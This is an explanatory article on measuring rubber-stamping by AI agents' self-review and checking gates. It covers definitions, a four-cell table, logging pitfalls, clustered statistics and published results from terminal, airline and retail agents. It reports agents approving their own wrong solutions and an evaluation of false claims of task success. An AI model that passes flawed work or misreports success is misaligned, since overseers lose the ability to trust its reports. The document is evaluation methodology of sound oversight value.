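# Measuring how often an AI agent's self-review approves its first proposed action

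## What a self-review step does and what rubber-stamping means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system, so that it can carry out tasks and not just write about them. The model picks an action, the surrounding software executes it, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Many developers add a self-review step to this cycle, in which the same model judges the action or solution it proposed, sometimes in a separate call. They hope the second look will expose mistakes before they do harm.

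Rubber-stamping is a failure in which the review takes place but approves flawed actions along with sound ones. A review that approves almost everything may be rubber-stamping, or the agent may rarely propose anything wrong. Telling these cases apart requires more than a count of approvals, and it requires fixed terms.

### One action, from proposal to execution

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a trip. The agent looks up the account and reservation using calls that only read data, which many designs let run without review. It then writes a call to `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. This call is the first proposal, meaning the action or complete solution that the agent puts forward before any review. The harness, the software around the model, holds the call and submits it for review along with the conversation and the airline's rules. The review might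 find that the number belongs to a different trip, that the fare does not allow cancellation, or that the customer has not yet confirmed.

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) reports tests of several versions of this arrangement with simulated airline and retail customers. In the simplest, the model that proposed the action receives it again with the conversation history and fills in three fields: a short reflection, a yes-or-no approval, and an optional correction. The paper's own system has a dedicated reviewer, the Director, which returns one of three verdicts. PASS lets the call run. REVISE stops it and has the agent correct its record of the task and propose again, and the Director reviews any new state-changing call. ABORT blocks the call. The Director normally runs on a stronger model than the agent, so it performs self-review only in a variant where both use the same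 model.

Verdicts come in other forms too. The critic in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) writes a critique and then APPROVE or REJECT. Its prompt requires it to approve a repeated action if the earlier attempt failed on a syntax error that the agent has since fixed, so an approval under that rule isn't evidence that the critic found the action sound. In the retail experiments in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer is again a separate model. It can approve a proposed call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. A request for information counts as a flag here, because the cancellation does not go ahead as proposed.

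An agent can execute an action that its review never approved. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate, also run by a separate model, that checks only state-changing calls and conversations the agent is about to give up on. The harness discards a flagged proposal without executing it and asks the agent for another. After two revisions of a state-changing call, the next proposal runs without any check so that the gate cannot hold up the agent forever.

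The order of the fields in the review affects the verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to judge hardware designs, giving the verdict first and the reason second. In 15 responses, the model worked through the logic after giving its verdict and reached the opposite conclusion. A harness that reads only the verdict field would have acted on the wrong answer. When Mahmud tested the order separately on three models, putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points.

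### Where the review takes place

Some review happens inside the response that contains the action. The model may consider one action in its reasoning, then choose another. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, call this an action revision. They found revisions in 6.0% of sampled steps when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose from a list of permitted household actions, and in 11.7% after they had trained it to predict the results of its actions. This kind of review has no verdict field to read, so they had another language model label the reasoning. A step without a revision may contain an unstated approval or no review at all.

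The review can also come in a later turn of the same conversation, where the harness asks the model to judge the proposal in its own earlier message. Or the harness can make a separate call to the same model and present the proposal as coming from outside. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action fixed and changed only where it appeared. Models tended to rate it as safer or more correct in their own earlier turn than in a fresh conversation. An approval rate measured with one placement therefore does not carry over to the other.

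Finally, the agent may wait until it has a complete solution before reviewing it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the earliest point when a complete solution existed, then examined what the agent did to check it. This kind of review can include running tests and inspecting files, so it can produce evidence the agent didn't have when it wrote the solution. It also gives one outcome for a whole chain of commands, so comparing an approval rate per solution with an approval rate per tool call means little.

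When an agent reflects after a failed attempt, as in the Reflexion method, it writes a note on what went wrong and carries it into the next attempt. This reflection belongs in none of the places above because there is no proposed action to approve or reject.

### Sound or flawed, approved or flagged

To judge the reviewer, an evaluator needs another source, such as a test suite or an expert who knows the airline's rules, to determine which proposals were wrong. Each reviewed first proposal then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was correct and whether the reviewer approved it.

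| | Approved | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | *a*: missed flaw | *b*: caught flaw |
| **Sound** | *c*: correct pass | *d*: false alarm |

With *N* for the total of all four cells, the rates are as follows.

| Rate | Definition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | share of reviewed first proposals that go ahead without a change of substance | (*a* + *c*) / *N* |
| Revision rate | share of reviewed first proposals that a substantively different action replaces | needs the replacement action |
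| Flaw rate | share of first proposals that are actually wrong or unsafe by an independent standard | (*a* + *b*) / *N* |
| Catch rate | share of flawed first proposals that the review flags | *b* / (*a* + *b*) |
| False-alarm rate | share of sound first proposals that the review flags | *d* / (*c* + *d*) |
| Rubber-stamp rate | share of flawed first proposals approved unchanged | *a* / (*a* + *b*) |
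| Repair rate | share of flawed first proposals that end up correct after review | needs the final result |
| Damage rate | share of correct first proposals that end up wrong after review | needs the final result |

The approval rate and the revision rate may not add up to 100%, because the agent may drop a flagged cancellation without replacing it. The repair rate covers every flawed proposal, including those the review missed. Luo and colleagues use a narrower measure that covers only the errors the agent's own checks exposed. If an agent makes 20 errors, catches 10 and fixes 5 of those, their measure is 50% and the repair rate is 25%.

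Real logs don't always fit the four cells. Luo and colleagues add a column for checks that crash, time out or otherwise give no usable answer, and reporting these separately is better than counting them as approvals. A flag may also fail to stop the action. In *Think Before You Act*, the agent may resubmit a flagged call that it considers correct, so the same flawed cancellation can be caught and still go through. The formulas hold only when a flag stops the proposed action. Otherwise, an evaluator has to record the verdict and the outcome separately.

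A flaw in a proposal can be an own flaw, which is an error the agent made in normal operation, or a planted flaw, which is a known error the evaluator adds to see whether the review flags it. The evaluator measures false alarms by having the agent review a matched sound copy, which is the same proposal without the planted flaw.

### Three meanings of "rubber-stamp rate"

People often use "rubber-stamping" to mean a high overall approval rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that human users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Anthropic took this as a sign that many were approving by reflex, but conceded that most of the commands were probably safe, in which case a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them.

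The overall approval rate also depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Yang and colleagues ran their retail agent with a lenient, a balanced and a strict prompt for the Director, without changing the underlying models. By their counts, the Director approved about 72% of what it reviewed under the lenient prompt and about 28% under the strict one. Between those two prompts, the share of executed state-changing calls that were correct rose only from 83.4% to 87.7%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 50.9% to 45.3%. The agent's later proposals also changed with the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well the Director detects errors, but it does show that a developer can cut the approval rate by more than half and gain little accuracy.

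The rubber-stamp rate can also mean the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer approves. Anthropic measured this as well, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, a rubber-stamp rate of 86.4%. This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, because the testers should have refused every one of those commands.

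Rubber-stamping can also be measured as the share of verdicts that would have been the same whatever the agent had proposed. This is closest to the everyday meaning of approving whatever is submitted. Logs only contain verdicts on proposals the agent actually made, so an evaluator has to swap in different proposals and run the review again. A reviewer that rejects everything would also score 100% on this measure, even though it lets no flaws through.

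From here on, "rubber-stamp rate" means the share of flawed first proposals that the review approves unchanged. It measures how often review misses the errors it is meant to stop, and an evaluator can compute it from verdicts and correctness labels. A reviewer that refuses everything would have a rate of zero, so evaluators also need to report the approval rate for sound proposals.

Mahmud's results show that an approval rate can be very misleading on its own. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of hardware modules, one buggy and one correct, built to the same specification. The models reviewed code they had not written themselves. GPT-4.1 approved fewer of the buggy modules than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% against 3.5%), but it also approved far fewer of the correct ones (41.2% against 98.2%), so an engineer who relied on it would spend much of the day looking for bugs that do not exist.

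### Two reviewers that both approve 98%

If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 are flawed, a reviewer that rejects 20 at random has the same 98% approval rate as one that rejects exactly the 20 flawed ones.

| | Random reviewer (average) | Exact reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and approved | 19.6 | 0 |
| Flawed and flagged | 0.4 | 20 |
| Sound and approved | 960.4 | 980 |
| Sound and flagged | 19.6 | 0 |
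| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Rubber-stamp rate | 98% | 0% |
| Approval rate for sound proposals | 98% | 100% |

The random reviewer catches no flaws in about two runs out of three. On average, it approves flawed and sound proposals at the same rate, as does any reviewer whose verdicts don't depend on soundness. The gap between those two rates distinguishes the reviewers, but the overall approval rate doesn't show it.

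A high rubber-stamp rate alone does not show whether the reviewer was careless or lacked the information it needed to object. Suppose the agent proposes cancelling a reservation whose fare forbids cancellation, but the material the reviewer receives omits that rule. A careful reviewer would check the reservation number, find the customer's confirmation and approve. A reviewer that checked nothing would also approve, and both approvals would be counted in the same cell of the table.

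Published results leave the same uncertainty. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the retail agent, Yang and colleagues found that 70.3% of executed state-changing calls were correct without a reviewer, 72.2% when Qwen3-8B also acted as Director, and 85.5% when GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1 may have been more capable, or it may have checked another model's work more closely than Qwen3-8B checked its own. On the airline tasks the figures were 72.7%, 87.0% and 89.0%, so the small model could be a useful reviewer on some tasks. Deciding between the explanations requires experiments that separate inability from failure to check, and the remedy depends on the result. A reviewer that lacks the fare rule can be given it, but one that never compares the call with the rule needs a different review procedure.

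## Counting approvals and revisions in logged runs

To calculate an approval rate from a log, the evaluator finds each review, recovers the first proposal, reads the verdict, compares the proposal with what the agent executed, and chooses a denominator. The choices made at each step can change the result.

The invented log below covers one run of the airline agent. The agent's harness sends state-changing calls to the same model for review and runs lookups without review.

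| Line | Proposed call | Verdict | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_user(user="u311")` | no review | yes |
| 2 | `get_reservation(id="K7Q2")` | no review | yes |
| 3 | `cancel_reservation(id="K7Q2")` | APPROVE | yes |
| 4 | `update_bags(id="M4T9", total=3)` | REJECT | no |
| 5 | `update_bags(id="M4T9", total=2)` | APPROVE | yes |
| 6 | `send_voucher(user="u311", amount=50)` | REJECT | no |
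| 7 | `send_voucher(amount=50.00, user="u311")` | APPROVE | yes |
| 8 | `update_phone(user="u311", phone="555-0142")` | timed out | yes |

Lines 3 to 8 contain six reviews. Lines 1 and 2 contain none, so their two lookups can't count as approvals. Other harnesses don't pair one review with one action. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that reviews its results at the end of a response if it has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes, among other triggers. The agent also reuses a finished review as long as the evidence behind it hasn't changed. A single end-of-response review may cover ten actions, and an evaluator should count a reused review only once.

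The first proposals are on lines 3, 4, 6 and 8. Lines 5 and 7 are second attempts at actions the evaluator has already counted. If the agent reviews only complete solutions, the evaluator must first find the earliest point when a complete solution existed, as Luo and colleagues did for terminal agents.

The reviewer approved one of the four first proposals and rejected two. The review of the phone number timed out, and the harness ran the call anyway, so that call needs its own category.

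The next step is to compare each first proposal with the action that ran. The cancellation ran as proposed. The bag total changed from three to two, which is a revision. The reviewer rejected the voucher call, but it ran with only its arguments reordered and 50 written as 50.00, so nothing of substance changed. Two of the three first proposals with a readable verdict therefore ran substantively unchanged, an approval rate of 67%. Other ways of counting give very different rates.

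| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| First proposals that received APPROVE, out of those with a verdict | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| APPROVE verdicts, out of all reviews | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| First proposals that went ahead without a change of substance, out of those with a verdict | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| The same, with the timeout counted as an approval | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Executed calls that match the agent's first proposal, lookups included | 5 of 6 (83%) |

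The 33% is useful for studying the reviewer's verdicts, and the 67% for studying how review affected the agent's actions. The 83% is the least useful because it includes two unreviewed lookups and a call whose review failed.

### When the log has a verdict field

Counting is easiest when the reviewer has to enter its verdict in a field. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the critic reviews every call that would change the environment or end the task, and the harness saves the exact messages of every model call. An evaluator can read each proposal and its verdict directly from the saved messages.

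Counting revisions also requires checking what followed each rejection. The critic returns its reason to the agent, and each proposal uses part of a limited budget even if it is rejected. With the critic, 15.0% of runs on solvable tasks exhausted the budget, compared with 0.6% for the same kind of agent without one. If the budget runs out right after a rejection, the agent cannot propose a replacement, so the rejected proposal counts as neither an approval nor a revision.

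Failed reviews can also be counted as approvals. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) paused programs that an agent had written and asked the same model whether to change them before they continued. In 391 of 432 reviews (90.5%), the program continued unchanged. However, 13 of those 391 reviews produced malformed replies and 12 hit service errors, and in these cases the harness continued the program by default. Excluding these 25 failures, the model chose to continue in 366 of 407 reviews (89.9%).

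The correction is small here, but its size depends on how often reviews fail and how the harness responds. In Ning and colleagues' household tasks with a faster reviewer, the harness treated a malformed review as an error in the plan and started its usual recovery procedure. An evaluator who looked only at what happened to the plan could mistake this for an objection by the reviewer.

An unchanged program is also weaker evidence of approval than an APPROVE field. In half of the 432 reviews, the model could only continue the program or edit the data in its next tool call, so it had no way to reject the whole plan.

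### When the review is buried in reasoning text

If the agent reconsiders an action within its reasoning, the evaluator has to decide from the text whether the agent revised it. Che and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label revisions, giving it only the reasoning and final action of each step. For each version of their agent and each prompt format, they randomly sampled 300 steps from those with some reasoning and a readable action.

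An independent review confirmed only 40 of 60 steps that the labelling model had marked as revisions. Most of the errors occurred when the agent was searching several places. An agent that plans to look in the drawer and then in the cabinet has a single plan, but the model sometimes labelled its choice of where to start as a revision.

If two thirds of the labels are right, the revision rate falls from 6.0% to 4.0% for the untrained agent and from 11.7% to 7.8% for the agent trained to predict the results of its actions. Sixty steps are a small sample, so the 95% interval for the share of correct labels is wide, from about 54% to 77%. This range gives the untrained agent a revision rate of 3.2% to 4.6%, not counting any revisions the labelling model missed.

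Finding missed revisions requires reading steps that the model labelled as having none, and the reported review covers only steps labelled as revisions. The full correction is:

revision rate = (labelled rate × share of labels that are right) + (share of steps not labelled × share of those that contain a revision)

If just over 2% of the untrained agent's unlabelled steps contained a missed revision, the rate would go back up to 6.0%. Ruling that out would require reading more than 60 unlabelled steps, because even if a reader found no revision in 60, the true share could still be as high as 5%.

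Labelling errors can also distort comparisons between agents. The untrained agent revised in 18 of 300 steps (6.0%) and the trained agent in 35 of 300 (11.7%), according to the labels. If the labels are equally reliable for both agents, the trained one still revises about twice as often. But the review produced one figure for all 60 steps, so it can't show whether reliability differed between the agents. If all 18 of the untrained agent's revision labels were right but only half of the trained agent's 35 were, the difference would disappear. A better audit would sample each agent's steps separately.

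The prompt format also had a large effect. When Che and colleagues removed the list of permitted actions from the prompt, the labelled rates dropped to 0.7% and 2.3%, or 2 and 7 steps out of 300. Differences between counts this small can easily be due to chance.

Turning a revision rate into an approval rate is even harder. Counting every step without a revision as an approval would give the untrained agent with the list a 94% approval rate, even though the same labelling model found that the agent weighed two or more actions in only 7.7% of steps. Most of the steps counted as approvals would therefore show no comparison of alternatives.

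### When two actions count as the same

To decide whether the executed action differs from the first proposal, the evaluator can start by normalising both calls: putting the arguments in a fixed order, writing numbers and dates in one format and filling in default values. If the calls then match, they are the same action. If they still differ, the evaluator checks whether both would change the environment in the same way and return the same information when run from the same state. If so, the edit is cosmetic and doesn't count as a revision.

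*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives an example that normalising would probably miss. Two restaurant searches return the same restaurants, though one uses "NYC" as the location and the other uses "New York".

In the invented log, the revision rate depends on the rule used. Comparing the exact text gives two revisions out of three (67%), because the voucher call is written differently the second time. The rule above gives one (33%). Comparing only tool names gives none (0%), because the agent used `update_bags` both times.

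The matching rule can change the count just as much in real data. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask for permission before acting. When an agent asked, the harness approved the request, let the agent continue and compared the resulting call with the expected one. Under strict matching, 0% to 50% of calls matched, depending on the model, so at least half counted as changed. Human auditors then read a sample of 40 calls and judged every one equivalent to the expected call.

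A loose rule, by contrast, can miss real revisions. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares the work of different coding agents, treats two search commands as equivalent if more than half of their combined distinct words appear in both. By that standard, `grep -r refund tests/` and `grep -r refund src/` are the same action, since they share three of five words. This may be good enough for comparing two agents' general approaches, but an agent that moves its search from the tests to the source code may have corrected a real mistake.

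A language model can also judge each pair. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label pairs of tool calls as agreeing or contradictory. GPT-4.1 labeled 93.9% of 343 pairs that used the same tool with different arguments as contradictory, but it also gave that label to 2.3% of 1,602 identical pairs. At that error rate, an agent that never changed anything would still appear to revise about 2% of its actions, which matters when the true rate may be 4%. Ordinary code should therefore check for exact matches first and pass only the remaining pairs to the model. Human labels agreed with GPT-4.1's on 29 of 30 pairs, but 30 pairs are too few to establish how well it handles near-identical calls.

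A log seldom shows whether a rejected call would have had the same effect as its replacement, because the rejected call never ran. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes training examples that contain an original action, its revision and the observed result of the revision. The instructions for the model that checks these examples forbid it from imagining a result for the original action.

An evaluator can obtain the missing result by replaying the run. Ning and colleagues rebuilt the environment in an isolated workspace up to the point of the review, then ran alternative edits from there. They checked the rebuilt run against the original record, including tool calls, observations and final files, allowing for differences in file timestamps. For an airline, the evaluator would need a test copy of the reservation database to check whether two calls are equivalent without cancelling a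 real trip.

### Three traps in the logs of a checking gate

JevAct, the gate in *Think Before You Act*, uses a separate model to check the agent's actions, so its figures are not self-review rates. But three pitfalls in its design apply equally to self-review logs.

The harness never stores a flagged draft. It also drops the gate's feedback after the agent's next attempt, so the saved conversation contains only proposals that went ahead. An evaluator who worked from that conversation would conclude that the gate had never flagged a draft. The developers kept a separate count of drafts sent back, but the count doesn't show what the agent changed or whether it resubmitted the same call.

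The second trap is that once the agent has used up its revisions, its final proposal runs unchecked. In the saved conversation, this proposal looks like an approved action, even if the gate rejected every earlier version. For a hand-off, where the agent transfers the customer to a human or says it can do no more, the limit is one revision.

Third, only some actions trigger a check, and the selection varies between benchmarks. On airline tasks, the gate checks state-changing calls. On telecom tasks, where the agent helps customers fix their phones, it also checks hand-offs. The developers switched off the hand-off check for airline tasks because in tests it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in runs that otherwise succeeded. On telecom tasks, a keyword filter first picks out messages in which the agent seems to be giving up, so the check may miss a hand-off message that is worded unusually.

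The table shows the average number of drafts the gate sent back per run for the six agents tested on all three benchmarks. BFCL is a set of multi-turn tasks that test whether a model calls the right functions.

| Agent | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.19 | 1.30 | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.36 | 1.38 | 0.04 |
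| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

With the other agents included, the telecom figures run from 0.10 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gate checks more kinds of action on telecom tasks, so these figures don't show that it is stricter there. Converting them into approval rates would also require the number of proposals the gate checked. GPT-4.1's 0.39 on airline tasks comes to about 58 drafts over 150 runs. One call can account for two drafts, so they may come from 58 different runs or from fewer than 30.

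A harness can avoid all three traps by saving the proposal before the review begins. Sawarni and colleagues freeze each proposed call and only then decide at random whether to review it. The record should also contain:

- the verdict, with separate values for "no check" and "no answer"
- the reviewer's feedback
- the number of the attempt
- the action that finally ran, linked to the first proposal.

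The harness has to save approved proposals as well as revised ones. An approval rate can't be calculated from a collection that contains only revisions, like the training examples in *Agent-Editing World Model*, because the total number of proposals is unknown.

### Per action, per state-changing action or per run

The same number of flags gives different rates depending on whether an evaluator divides it by all actions, by state-changing actions or by runs, as a smaller test of JevAct shows. In a single pass over 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gate raised 0.38 flags per task, or 19 in total. The developers also ran a version that flagged every state-changing call once, whatever it contained, and this averaged 1.00 flags per task. The agent therefore makes roughly one state-changing call per task, and the gate let at least 62% of those calls pass at the first attempt. If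 each run also contained nine lookups (an assumed number), there would be 500 actions in total, and about 96% of them would have gone ahead without a flag.

The rate per state-changing action is usually the best of these for judging a reviewer, because a wrong cancellation does more harm than a wrong lookup. The rate per action depends mostly on how many lookups the agent makes. An agent that checks the reservation three times before cancelling it will score higher than one that checks once, even if the reviewer treats their cancellations identically. Some lookups deserve review, such as those that expose private data, and an evaluator can report those separately.

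An operator can use the rate per run to see how many conversations the review interferes with. The rate depends on run length, since a longer run offers more chances for a flag. If a reviewer approves 98% of proposals and the flags fall independently, 82% of runs with ten reviews will pass without a flag, but only 67% of runs with twenty.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent proposes several tool calls in one turn. In Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer either approves the whole batch or replaces it, and they count the batch as one decision. Counting each call separately would turn one rejection of a four-call batch into four rejections.

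### Why actions from one run are not independent

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs with ten reviews each, and the reviewer approves 900 of the 1,000 first proposals and flags the rest. If the flags are independent of each other, about 35 of the runs will have none. If instead the agent misread the customer's request in ten runs and the reviewer flagged everything it proposed in them, 90 runs will have no flags, although the approval rate is still 90%.

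Real logs often fall between these extremes. Actions in the same run share a customer, a task and any early misunderstanding, and a rejection changes what the agent proposes next. Failures can also cluster in a few tasks. In one set of 87 household tasks, Ning and colleagues recorded 51 invalid reviews when the reviewer could edit only the next call, and 28 of them came from two tasks.

The usual formula for a proportion treats the 1,000 reviews as separate observations. It gives a 95% interval of 88.1% to 91.9%, however the flags are distributed. Sawarni and colleagues instead add up the contributions within each run before they estimate the uncertainty. For an approval rate, their method amounts to:

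SE = √[ *n*/(*n* − 1) × Σ(*Aᵢ* − *rMᵢ*)² ] / Σ*Mᵢ*

SE is the standard error, *n* the number of runs, *Mᵢ* the number of reviewed first proposals in run *i*, *Aᵢ* the number of those approved, and *r* the overall approval rate. When all the flags fall in ten runs, the term in brackets is 0 − 9 = −9 for each of those runs and 10 − 9 = 1 for each of the other 90. The standard error is then 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 under the usual formula, and the interval widens to 84–96%.

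The bootstrap also estimates the uncertainty in the rate, but without a formula. The evaluator draws whole runs at random, with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this many times. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses 1,000 such draws for its step-by-step scores of agent behaviour.

Ignoring the grouping can produce false findings. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports that an analysis of how long lines of code survive had treated every line as a separate observation. Grouping the lines by project made the intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six of fifteen effects remained statistically significant. One of the effects that lost significance, for code committed at night, originally had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

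Grouping by run may not be enough if several runs attempt the same task. Sawarni and colleagues ran 228 retail tasks ten times with each agent and treated the 2,280 runs as independent. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of review on those tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the ten runs of each task should be grouped together, and probably each original task with its variant, since the researchers made half of the tasks by altering the other half. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals and groups them by original. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) has 284 measurements from 72 software issues, and its bootstrap resamples by issue.

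The same caution applies to the 90.5% of reviews in which Ning and colleagues' programs continued unchanged. All 432 reviews came from 36 saved program states, each reviewed 12 times, and those states came from only 19 tasks.

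## Checking verdicts against whether the agent's own work was correct

Approval counts alone can't complete the four-cell table. The evaluator also has to label the agent's own work as correct or wrong, without relying on the agent's opinion.

### Labelling a proposal by replay

The replay method that Ning and colleagues used to compare edits can also produce correctness labels. Suppose the airline agent makes two lookups and then proposes cancelling reservation K7Q2. The evaluator reruns the lookups in a fresh copy of the test database and runs the cancellation, whatever the reviewer decided. The evaluator then compares the resulting database with the one the customer's request and the airline's rules require.

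The label's accuracy depends on how closely the replay matches the original run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) requires every rerun action to reproduce its original result byte for byte, which works because the environment is deterministic. An agent that searched the live web might get different results when rerun. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that replay studies should measure and report how well their replays match the original runs, and criticizes earlier work for not doing so.

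Single actions are harder to label than complete solutions because many benchmarks grade only the final state. One option is to restore the state just before the action, let the agent finish the task several times, and compare its success with and without that action. *ReplayRCA* substitutes a different action and uses the agent's original one as the control. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, runs four continuations from each saved state and 16 when the result is borderline. This method measures whether an action affected the outcome, which isn't quite the same as whether the action was wrong. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong reservation may notice, rebook it and still pass.

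A formal model of the task can sometimes replace the replay. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the agent must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains, a program called VAL simulates the proposed plan. It checks that every move is legal (for example, that nothing sits on top of a block the agent picks up) and that the plan reaches the goal. This gives an exact label, but few everyday tasks have such a model.

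A language model that reads only the transcript is a poor substitute for either method. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports using such models to detect false claims of success on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. No combination of five judge models and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judge the full specification of the correct result didn't raise the score above 0.65 either.

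### Ten terminal agents and their first complete solutions

Luo and colleagues used replay to label the work of their ten terminal agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times. Three language models read each transcript, found the command that first completed a solution, and classified the agent's first round of checks as exposing an error, finding none, or giving no usable result. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to the completed solution in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

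In one task, the agent must finish a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* and compile it. GLM-5.2's first complete proof failed the official tests. The agent compiled it, read the error message, corrected one step and recompiled it without errors. This run therefore counts as a wrong first solution, an exposed error and a successful repair.

The table gives the averages over the ten agents.

| Measure | Average | Range |
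|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Exposed errors where the solution really was wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Correct solutions that passed the checks | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Passes where the solution really was correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
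| Wrong solutions with an exposed error that ended up correct | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and when a check found an error, the solution was usually wrong. A pass was much less informative. Nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed the first round of checks, and about half of all passes went to wrong solutions.

Luo and colleagues don't report how often solutions passed overall, but their other figures imply it. The share of solutions that are both correct and passed equals the share that are correct times the share of those that pass. It also equals the overall pass rate times the share of passes that are correct. Therefore:

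pass rate = (share of first solutions correct × share of correct solutions passed) / share of passes that are correct

On average, 31.93% of first solutions were correct, which gives 31.93% × 90.25% / 51.52% = 55.9%. This is approximate because the formula uses averages over ten agents. Applying it to each agent separately gives a mean of 54%.

| Agent | First solutions correct | Implied pass rate | Wrong solutions caught | Passes that were wrong |
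|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 37% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 40% | 72% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 43% | 71% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 45% | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 50% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 54% | 63% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 66% | 58% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 67% | 49% | 44% |
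| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 70% | 50% | 36% |

A reviewer with only a moderate approval rate can still approve many wrong solutions if most of the solutions are wrong. The approval rate here was 54%, but a perfect reviewer would have passed only 32% of these solutions. At the average rates, 1,000 first solutions would include about 319 correct ones, of which 288 pass, and 681 wrong ones, of which about 263 pass.

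Comparing agents by pass rate is just as misleading. Qwen3.5-9B passed the smallest share of its solutions and caught 70% of the wrong ones, yet 70% of the solutions it passed were wrong, because only 12% of its first solutions were correct. GPT-5.5 passed nearly twice as large a share and caught only half of its wrong solutions, but 64% of the solutions it passed were correct. GPT-5.5 isn't necessarily a worse reviewer despite its lower catch rate, since each agent reviewed its own errors and a stronger agent's errors may be harder to spot.

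Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Based on the figures for each agent, repairing errors that the first checks exposed accounts for only about 18.5 of those points. Agents probably also fixed some wrong solutions that had passed the first round, so the 39% that passed is an upper limit on the rubber-stamp rate.

### How far to trust these figures

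A "pass" in this study is weaker than an explicit approval. The labelling rules counted a pass if at least one check gave a positive result and none gave a negative one, so an agent could pass its own solution just by listing a file to confirm it existed. The rules also counted an error as exposed if the output plainly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice. The 61.43% therefore measures how often evidence of an error appeared in the output, and agents may have recognised a smaller share of errors.

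These reviews also took place after the agent had executed its commands. The catch rate may not apply to an agent that reviews a cancellation before executing it, using only the rules and the conversation.

Three language models acted as judges and labeled the transcripts. Luo and colleagues checked 20 transcripts by hand, and the judges scored between 77% and 87% against the corrected labels. Across the full set, all three judges agreed on the exact location of the first complete solution in 74% of transcripts and on the result of the checks in 85%. Majority votes settled 96% of transcripts, and the researchers used the most accurate judge's labels for the rest. One of the judges, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents.

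The judges' mistakes about where a complete solution appears could matter most, and the reported accuracy scores don't cover them. If the judges mark an unfinished draft as a complete solution, the official tests will fail it, and the agent's ordinary debugging will look like error detection. I'm less worried that the judges mistook passes for errors. If they had done this often, more than about 10% of the correct solutions would have appeared to fail the agent's checks.

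Replay added little uncertainty, since 2,498 of 2,549 replays (98%) produced a valid label. The figures exclude 107 of the 2,669 runs because the agent never completed a solution. Qwen3.6-27B accounted for 41 of these excluded runs.

The models almost always checked their work, and they seem to have done so without being told to. All ten agents used the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a terminal and requires an analysis, a plan and a list of commands at each turn. Its basic instructions don't tell the model to run tests or inspect its results before finishing, and the judges didn't count a bare statement that the work was done as a check. The models might check less often with another harness.

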